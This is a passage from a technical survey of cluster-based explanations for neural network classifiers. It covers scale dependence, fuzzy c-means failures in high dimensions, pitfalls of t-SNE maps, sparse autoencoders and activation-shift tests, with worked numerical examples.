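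They also assigned the training images to the clusters, which they had fitted to the evaluation images, and found that the least dominant clusters usually contained few training images. They conclude that the network gives weaker evidence for kinds of images it rarely saw in training. Neural collapse could also explain this. If training images lie closer to the class mean than new ones do, more of them will fall into the central clusters, and the outer clusters will contain few training images even if images of those kinds are common in the training data. CIFAR's training and test images come from the same collection, so a given kind of baby image should be about equally common in both. Comparing each cluster's share of the two sets would show which explanation is right.

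## What the cases share, and where distance parts from the decision

Every method so far describes an input by its closeness to groups of training examples or to learned centres. The first seven methods in the table add clusters to an already trained network, while the last five use closeness to compute the class scores.

| Method | Clustered data and layer | Membership | What the reader sees | Agreement with the network's answers |
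|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeganejou | Compressed activations, a middle convolutional layer | Fuzzy c-means or Gustafson-Kessel, highest level only | Medoid and saliency map | No measurement |
| Liu and Arık | Compressed activations, four depths | Student's t formula | Similar training images | 92% and 61% on new images |
| İrsoy and Alpaydın | Activations, two hidden layers | K-means, one cluster per layer | Paths and average images | Share of each class on each path |
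| Stano and colleagues | Activations of single units, convolutional layers | Two-curve mixture, cut to bits | Similar labelled scans | Tested retrieval of planted subgroups instead |
| Dreyer and colleagues | Relevance scores of feature maps, one layer | Gaussian mixture per class | Image patches, differences from the prototype | Indirect: removing a prototype's main maps lowered the class score |
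| Kauffmann and colleagues | Inputs or deep features | K-means, rewritten as a network | Heat map | Tested the heat maps against the clustering only |
| Yu, Dalvi and colleagues | Word vectors, every layer | Hard, by a trained classifier | Cluster members and a description | 71% to 99% on film reviews, training texts only |
| ProtoPNet | Image patches, last convolutional layer | Similarity score from distance | Matching patches | Similarities produce the scores |
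| DCNFIS | Features after the convolutional layers | Strength of one rule per class | Medoid and saliency map | Rule strength and a linear term produce the scores |
| ExPIC | Compressed image features | Nearest prototype | Whole training images | The nearest prototype decides |
| ProtoGMVAE | Latent space of an autoencoder | Probabilities from a separate branch | Decoded centres | Probabilities produce the scores |
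| FXP-Net | Compressed brain activity | Bell-shaped closeness, no fixed sum | Relevance of brain regions | 70% prototypes, 30% linear classifier |

Explaining a network with clusters added after training assumes that inputs close together at the chosen layer get their answers for similar reasons, and this assumption needs to be checked. Of the first seven methods, only Liu and Arık's comes with a count of how often the clusters and the network gave the same answer on new inputs.

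In a network with built-in clusters, closeness affects the scores by design, but how much it affects them remains an open question. The clusters can also be used to explain only that network's answers, so a hospital that wants to understand a classifier it already uses would have to replace it with a different one.

### The scale of the units

Distance depends on the scale of each unit, but the class scores don't have to. Suppose the last hidden layer has two units, the cluster centres are (0,0) and (4,3), and an input lies at (1,3). Its squared distances to the centres are 10 and 9, so with a fuzzifier of 2 its membership in the first cluster is 9/19, or 0.47.

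We can now divide the second unit's incoming weights and constant by 3 and triple the output layer's weights on that unit. The unit's activation shrinks to a third, so the product of weight and activation stays the same. Every possible input gets exactly the same class scores as before, but the explanation changes. The centres are now at (0,0) and (4,1) and the input is at (1,1), so the squared distances are 2 and 9, and the membership in the first cluster rises to 9/11, or 0.82. The nearest centre has changed too, so k-means would also assign the input to a different cluster.

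Real networks are less arbitrary than this example. Many training procedures penalise large weights, which favours a particular balance between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights. A unit that strongly affects the next layer then tends to have large activations too, so distances may match the decision more closely, though this is not guaranteed.

Shrinking the whole space uniformly doesn't affect fuzzy c-means, which uses only ratios of distances, but it does affect methods with a fixed width. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) reports that training an encoder with k-means-type objectives cut the total variance of its outputs to between 0.9% and 46% of the starting value. In the same experiments, Student's t objectives left the variance at between 0.7 and 4.7 times the starting value. With Liu and Arık's settings, an image at squared distances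 of 20 and 30 from two centres has memberships of 0.98 and 0.02. If the space shrank uniformly to 1% of its variance, distances would be a tenth as long and the memberships would be 0.51 and 0.49. Liu and Arık avoid this by fixing the radius of their sphere.

One remedy is whitening, which rescales and rotates the data until every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions correlate. The squared distance between a point $h$ and a centre $v$ becomes

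$$D = (h-v)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-v),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the points. Dividing a unit by 3 changes $\Sigma$ in a way that exactly cancels the change in $h - v$, so both versions of the network now give the same membership.

But whitening also gives noise as much weight as the direction that separates the clusters. For example, two equally large clusters in 100 dimensions might have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 10 apart. A typical point then has a squared distance of about 100 to its own centre and 200 to the other, and a membership of 0.67 in its own cluster. Whitening divides the separating direction by about 5.1, because the gap between the clusters accounts for most of the variance in that direction, and leaves the other 99 directions unchanged. The squared distances become about 99 and 103, and the membership falls to 0.51.

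Several methods in the table don't need whitening. In Gustafson-Kessel clustering and in Gaussian mixtures with full covariance matrices, rescaling a unit multiplies the distances or densities for all clusters by the same factor, which cancels in the memberships. However, these methods require estimating a large number of covariances. Rescaling a unit also doesn't change relevance scores of the form weight times activation, because the weight grows as the activation shrinks. This is another reason to cluster relevance scores rather than activations.

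Another remedy takes the measure of distance from the output weights:

$$D = \sum_k \big((w_k - \bar w)\cdot(h - v)\big)^2,$$

with $\bar w$ for the average of the class weight vectors, which softmax ignores. Two points are then close only if the network gives them similar class scores. In the two-unit example, suppose there are two classes and their weight vectors differ by (1,1). The difference in class scores between the input and the centres is 4 and 3, so the membership in the first cluster is 9/25, or 0.36, whichever version of the network the analyst uses.

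This measure of distance follows the decision closely but discards almost all other information. With ten classes it keeps at most nine directions, and with two classes only one. Horses facing left and horses facing right would merge if they had the same scores. The resulting explanation is also nearly circular, since "this image belongs to the cluster with a high score for horse" hardly explains why the network predicted "horse". The formula works only at the last hidden layer, because the effect of an earlier activation on the scores varies from input to input. An analyst could compute cluster membership with both this distance and the ordinary one. If an input is close to a centre by ordinary distance but far from it by this one, the resemblance comes mostly from features that do not affect the scores.

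### Fuzzy c-means in many dimensions

The examples also have only two units, so they don't show a problem that arises in larger layers. Klawonn and Höppner report in *What are clusters in high dimensions and are they difficult to find?* that, under fairly general assumptions, the relative distances from a point to its nearest and farthest neighbours tend to become almost identical in high dimensions. Suppose a point has squared distances of 1 and 9 to two centres, which gives it a membership of 0.90 in the first cluster. If the layer has 128 more units that contain only noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, they add about 32 to each squared distance. The squared distances become about 33 and 41, and the membership falls to 0.55. With 1,024 such units, it would be 0.51.

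When every point has nearly equal memberships, each centre moves close to the overall mean, because its new position is a mean of all the points with nearly equal weights. This makes the distances even more alike, and the next round pulls the centres closer still. In *Fuzzy C-Means in High Dimensional Spaces* (2011), Winkler, Klawonn and Kruse traced the problem to a local minimum of the objective at the overall mean. They concluded that fuzzy c-means works in high dimensions only if the centres start very close to the true ones. In *Problems of Fuzzy c-Means Clustering and Similar Algorithms* (2010), the same researchers blamed the use of distance ratios to make memberships add up to 1. Having many centres has a similar effect to having many dimensions, although having fewer centres than dimensions lowers the effective number of dimensions.

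Tiwari and Rathore give a formula for when the collapse can occur. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the total variance that lies along the single direction with the most variance. Placing all the centres on the overall mean becomes a stable solution once the fuzzifier exceeds

$$m_G = \frac{1}{1-2\lambda}.$$

There is no such limit if one direction accounts for half the variance or more. The limit was 1.18 for a million ImageNet photographs described by the 512 outputs of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, and 1.09 for the 1,024 outputs of DINOv3, another image network. Some centres merge even below the limit. With 1,024 clusters on the CLIP data, the centres stayed distinct at a fuzzifier of 1.05, but only 56% did at 1.1.

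The formula also applies to a network with fully developed neural collapse. If it has ten equally common classes, the variance is spread evenly over nine directions, so $\lambda$ is 1/9 and the limit is 1.29. The conventional fuzzifier of 2 is above the limit for any such network with more than five classes. Centres that start on the class means would stay on them, but centres that start near the overall mean could get stuck there, even though the classes are about as far apart as they can be.

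The simplest remedy is a smaller fuzzifier. In the example with 128 noisy units, a fuzzifier of 1.1 restores the membership of 0.90. Memberships can remain soft at such values. Tiwari and Rathore chose fuzzifiers between 1.03 and 2 for their seven standard data sets, and the average largest membership was between 0.53 and 0.91. But the right value depends on the noise as well as the overlap. When Tiwari and Rathore put the same 256 overlapping clusters into 3, 16 and 128 dimensions, the best-matching fuzzifier fell from 1.4 to 1.1 to 1.02. A membership of 0.7 at one layer therefore can't be compared with 0.7 at another, even when the analyst adjusts the fuzzifier for each.

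Compressing the activations first, as Yeganejou did, removes noisy dimensions, but also any direction that the network relies on but in which the activations vary little. Starting from k-means helps keep the centres away from the overall mean, though the k-means solution can be a poor start. For example, in one of five runs on a simulated scan of a whole head, Tiwari and Rathore's method ended with a worse (12% higher) objective than ordinary fuzzy c-means reached from random points.

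Other remedies change the measure of distance. Himmelspach and Conrad, in *The Effect of Noise and Outliers on Fuzzy Clustering*, compared several on artificial data with four clusters in two dimensions and values near zero in 18 others. Attribute weighting learns how much each feature counts in each cluster. Multivariate fuzzy c-means computes a separate membership for every feature, and the last method in the table adds a typicality for every feature. The numbers in the table are the total distance between the centres each method found and the true ones.

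| Method | Clean data | With 300 noise points spread over all dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute weighting | 13.41 | 95.24 |
| Membership per feature | 0.019 | 12.81 |
| Membership and typicality per feature | 0.310 | 0.709 |

Attribute weighting failed because it gives more weight to features that vary little within a cluster, and the 18 useless features hardly varied. In a hidden layer, it could give most of the weight to units that are almost always zero. Separate memberships did much better, but with 512 units and ten clusters they produce 5,120 numbers per input, which somebody has to average or select from. All the runs started from the true centres, so they show only whether a method stays near a good solution, not whether it can find one.

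Possibilistic clustering avoids the ratios that Winkler and colleagues criticise. But Himmelspach and Conrad warn that in high dimensions a cluster's members and an outlier can be at similar distances from its centre, which makes typicalities uninformative too. Das, Pratihar and Das (2025), in *Hyperbolic Fuzzy C-Means with Adaptive Weight-based Filtering for Clustering in Non-Euclidean Spaces*, use hyperbolic distance, which grows rapidly towards the edge of the space and suits tree-like data, and they report large gains on such data. For explaining a classifier, hyperbolic distance seems less suitable than Euclidean distance, because the output layer computes ordinary weighted sums and a curved distance has even less connection with them.

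Some of the faint memberships come from the fuzzifier rather than from high dimensions. The fuzzifier gives nearly every point some membership in every cluster, however far away (Klawonn and Höppner, 2003). With 100 clusters, many small memberships can add up to a large share without meaning anything.

### Another start, another number of clusters

Suppose a point has memberships of 0.90 and 0.10, and the analyst asks for three clusters instead of two. The first cluster splits in two, and each new centre is at a squared distance of 1 from the point. The memberships become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05. A reader might think the point is a borderline case, although neither the network nor the input has changed.

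The starting points can affect the result of clustering even when the clusters are well separated. On 16 such clusters in three dimensions, fuzzy c-means started from random points reached an objective on average about 3% higher than Tiwari and Rathore reached from a k-means start. Their method was not fully reproducible. With the same random seed, one run on those clusters ended with an objective 44% above the usual solution's on one graphics processor and matched it on another, presumably because the processors round numbers differently. Keeping the best of many runs helps, but runs with almost equal objectives can still group particular inputs differently. An explanation could therefore include the share of runs in which the input kept the same neighbours.

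An ordinary significance test on finished clusters can't settle whether they are real. If k-means splits 100 points from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the two halves have means of about −0.8 and 0.8. The test would find overwhelming evidence of two groups because it doesn't account for how k-means separated the points. *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (2026) develops a correction for clusters of latent features. The method calculates how far the data could change along a line before the encoder or any step of k-means behaved differently. The test then compares the observed difference only with data that would have produced the same clusters. The calculation assumes one fixed random start, so it can't show whether another start would have produced the same clusters.

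### Two-dimensional maps

Many researchers look for clusters in a two-dimensional map of the latent space instead, usually made with t-SNE or UMAP. In *Concept splatters*, Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner (2022) show such a map for a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST. The ten classes form four groups, and some bags and trousers lie near the dresses, apparently because they are also long and narrow. Grossmann and colleagues suggest treating dense regions of a map as the basic categories the network has learned, but add that people may not find the members of a latent cluster similar.

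The step from map to latent space is riskier than it looks. For each point $i$, t-SNE turns the squared distances $D_{ij}$ to the other points into neighbour probabilities proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_{ij}}{2\sigma_i^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. It then arranges the points in the plane so that a similar formula gives similar probabilities there. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies all these terms for a point by the same factor, which disappears when they are scaled to add up to 1. The map therefore stays the same.

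The proofs in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) rely on the fact that adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't affect t-SNE. Suppose all squared distances are 1 within two clusters and 100 between them, which gives a silhouette score of 0.9. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance makes all the points almost equally far apart and lowers the score to 0.005, but t-SNE can still draw exactly the same map of two tight groups. Noise in many dimensions also adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Because this affects fuzzy c-means, it can give nearly equal memberships even when the t-SNE map shows crisp clusters.

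Bergam and colleagues also prove the reverse, that two nearly identical data sets can produce completely different maps. They changed the distances between 200 equally spaced points by at most about 1% and obtained a range of very different maps. In another experiment, they added a single point at the mean of the data, and the map no longer showed two real clusters. t-SNE also cannot show one point as far away from all the rest. Distant outliers often end up inside a cluster, so a map hides unfamiliar inputs, just as memberships that add up to 1 do.

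Bergam and colleagues cite earlier proofs that t-SNE shows clusters if they are round and well separated in the original space, so a map of a collapsed network may well be accurate. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025), however, shows two UMAP maps of the same data with the same settings, and one class appears to cut another in two in only one of them. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) explains that separate clusters can overlap in a map because the plane has too little room, and that one t-SNE setting makes the picture look more like discrete groups or more like a continuum.

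It is safer to cluster in the full latent space and use the map only to display the result. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found their hidden classes with a t-SNE map, but the accuracy of the output layer they then trained is much stronger evidence for those classes than the map is.

### Features that add up

Clusters suit inputs that come in distinct kinds. If features combine freely, there are soon too many combinations for each to have its own centre. Suppose ten independent features, such as stripes, whiskers and a dark background, are each present or absent, and each adds its own direction to the activation vector when present. They produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and an eleventh feature would double that number. Eight centres are enough to distinguish every combination of three features, but each centre then averages over the other seven. Those seven account for 70% of the variance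 if all ten features are equally strong and present half the time.

Graded memberships help only a little. If one cluster centre is at (1,0) for stripes and another is at (0,1) for whiskers, an image with both features at full strength, at (1,1), has memberships of 0.5 and 0.5. So does an image with both at half strength, at (0.5,0.5). Memberships must add up to 1, so a higher membership for one feature means a lower membership for another, even if the image has no less of that other feature.

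A sparse autoencoder describes activations by directions that can add up. As *SAIF* (2025) defines it, an encoder converts an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list of numbers, $a$, most of which are zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector:

$$a = \sigma(h W_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad h = \sum_j a_j d_j + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function such as one that sets negative values to zero, $d_j$ is the direction for entry $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is the part the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The entries of $a$ are called latents. K-means is an extreme case where exactly one latent is active, always with the value 1, and its direction is the cluster centre. For the ten features, a perfect sparse autoencoder would need ten latents instead of 1,024 centres.

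*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* lists the difficulties of using sparse autoencoders in practice: the analyst has to balance accurate reconstruction against sparsity, choose the number of latents, and keep latents from staying permanently inactive. The analyst has to choose the number of clusters too. A sparse autoencoder also learns to reconstruct activations, not to predict answers, so it can devote a latent to grass even if grass has no effect on the class score. And a reader has to combine many active latents, whereas a cluster provides one group of examples to look at.

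The same paper compared several ways of tracking a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it worked through mathematical problems. It sorted the model's states into 12 groups and coloured each word of the solution by its group. Sparse autoencoder latents did no better than raw activations. With both, the groups changed at seemingly arbitrary points and mostly followed the wording. A small encoder trained to predict its own next state gave groups that lasted for whole phases, such as setting up a problem or checking a result. The main evidence for these findings is a set of example plots.

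Some recent results favour clusters. *From Directions to Regions*, which gives each cluster a few directions of its own, tried to steer language models by changing their activations. Its cluster centres worked better than sparse autoencoder latents in most settings, typically with about twice the score for coherence and for matching the intended concept. This is compatible with the argument about ten features, because a model may use some features that combine freely and others that come in groups. A method with both regions and directions can describe both kinds.

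### Moving an activation to another centre

If an explanation attributes an answer to a cluster, moving the activation to another cluster should change the answer. To test this, an analyst takes an input near centre $v_a$, shifts its activation vector towards centre $v_b$, and runs the rest of the network on

$$h(t) = h + t\,(v_b - v_a).$$

The explanation predicts not only that the answer will change but when. If $D_a$ and $D_b$ are the squared distances from $h$ to the two centres, the nearest centre changes at

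$$t_{\text{cluster}} = \frac{D_b - D_a}{2\,\lVert v_b - v_a\rVert^2}.$$

For the centres (0,0) and (4,0) and the point (1,1), this is 8/32, or a quarter of the step. But the shift doesn't change the second activation, which is the only one the cat classifier in the earlier example uses, so the classifier outputs "cat" throughout. The test would show that these clusters are unrelated to this decision.

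Researchers have made such shifts in language models, mostly to control what the models write. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) runs k-means separately on the activations for two concepts, matches the centres of one with those of the other, and adapts the shift to the input's distances from the centres. *IDEEA* (2026) pairs each cluster of unwanted examples with one cluster of wanted examples, chooses a pair according to where the activation lies, and shifts the activation along the line between that pair's centres. *From Directions to Regions* also uses its centres to shift activations.

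*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) clusters the possible continuations of a text and makes a prediction closer to what an explanation would predict. If a cluster's direction reflects a cause of the model's choice, strengthening that direction should make continuations from the cluster more likely, and weakening it should make them less likely. The test measures this shift in preference directly. However, the direction is computed from the relevance scores of one representative continuation, so the test uses an example from the cluster rather than its centre.

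*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows why the test is worth doing. It looked for groups of latents that together represent a state of the model, and checked whether they predicted the text and whether changing them (steering) changed it. The two checks agreed for only one group, which seemed to distinguish first, second and third person. Steering with that group produced the intended kind of text 67% of the time in one direction and 43% in another. An evaluator recognised only 7% of the second-person texts as such even without steering. The other groups might have looked just as convincing to someone who only read their members.

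Successful steering shows that a large enough push towards a centre can produce a certain output, but not that an ordinary input's position caused its original answer. The shifted activation may also be one that no real input would produce. As in Yu, Dalvi and colleagues' subtraction test, another centre with the same label is a better control than a random vector. A shift of the same length towards that centre should leave the answer unchanged.

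Work on image classifiers has come close to this test. *Projective Latent Interventions for Understanding and Fine-tuning Classifiers* (2020) moved the clusters of trucks and cars apart in a two-dimensional map of a CIFAR-10 network and retrained the network to match. Its scores on those classes rose by around 5%. But retraining changes the weights, so the result doesn't test the explanation of the original network. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) intervenes on an already trained model for breast images, but it changes sparse autoencoder latents rather than cluster centres. It keeps only the most important latents or sets them to zero, then measures the change in the output.

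At the last hidden layer of an image classifier, the test needs no new images or training. If the clusters around $v_a$ and $v_b$ have labels $a$ and $b$, the score of $b$ overtakes that of $a$ at

$$t_{\text{network}} = \frac{s_a - s_b}{(w_b - w_a)\cdot(v_b - v_a)},$$

provided the denominator is positive. An analyst could compute both values of $t$ for every test image and plot one against the other. If the points lie near the diagonal, distance to the centres follows the decision between these two classes, and images far from the diagonal are those for which an explanation by clusters would mislead. At earlier layers, the analyst would have to run the remaining layers at several values of $t$ to find where the answer changes.
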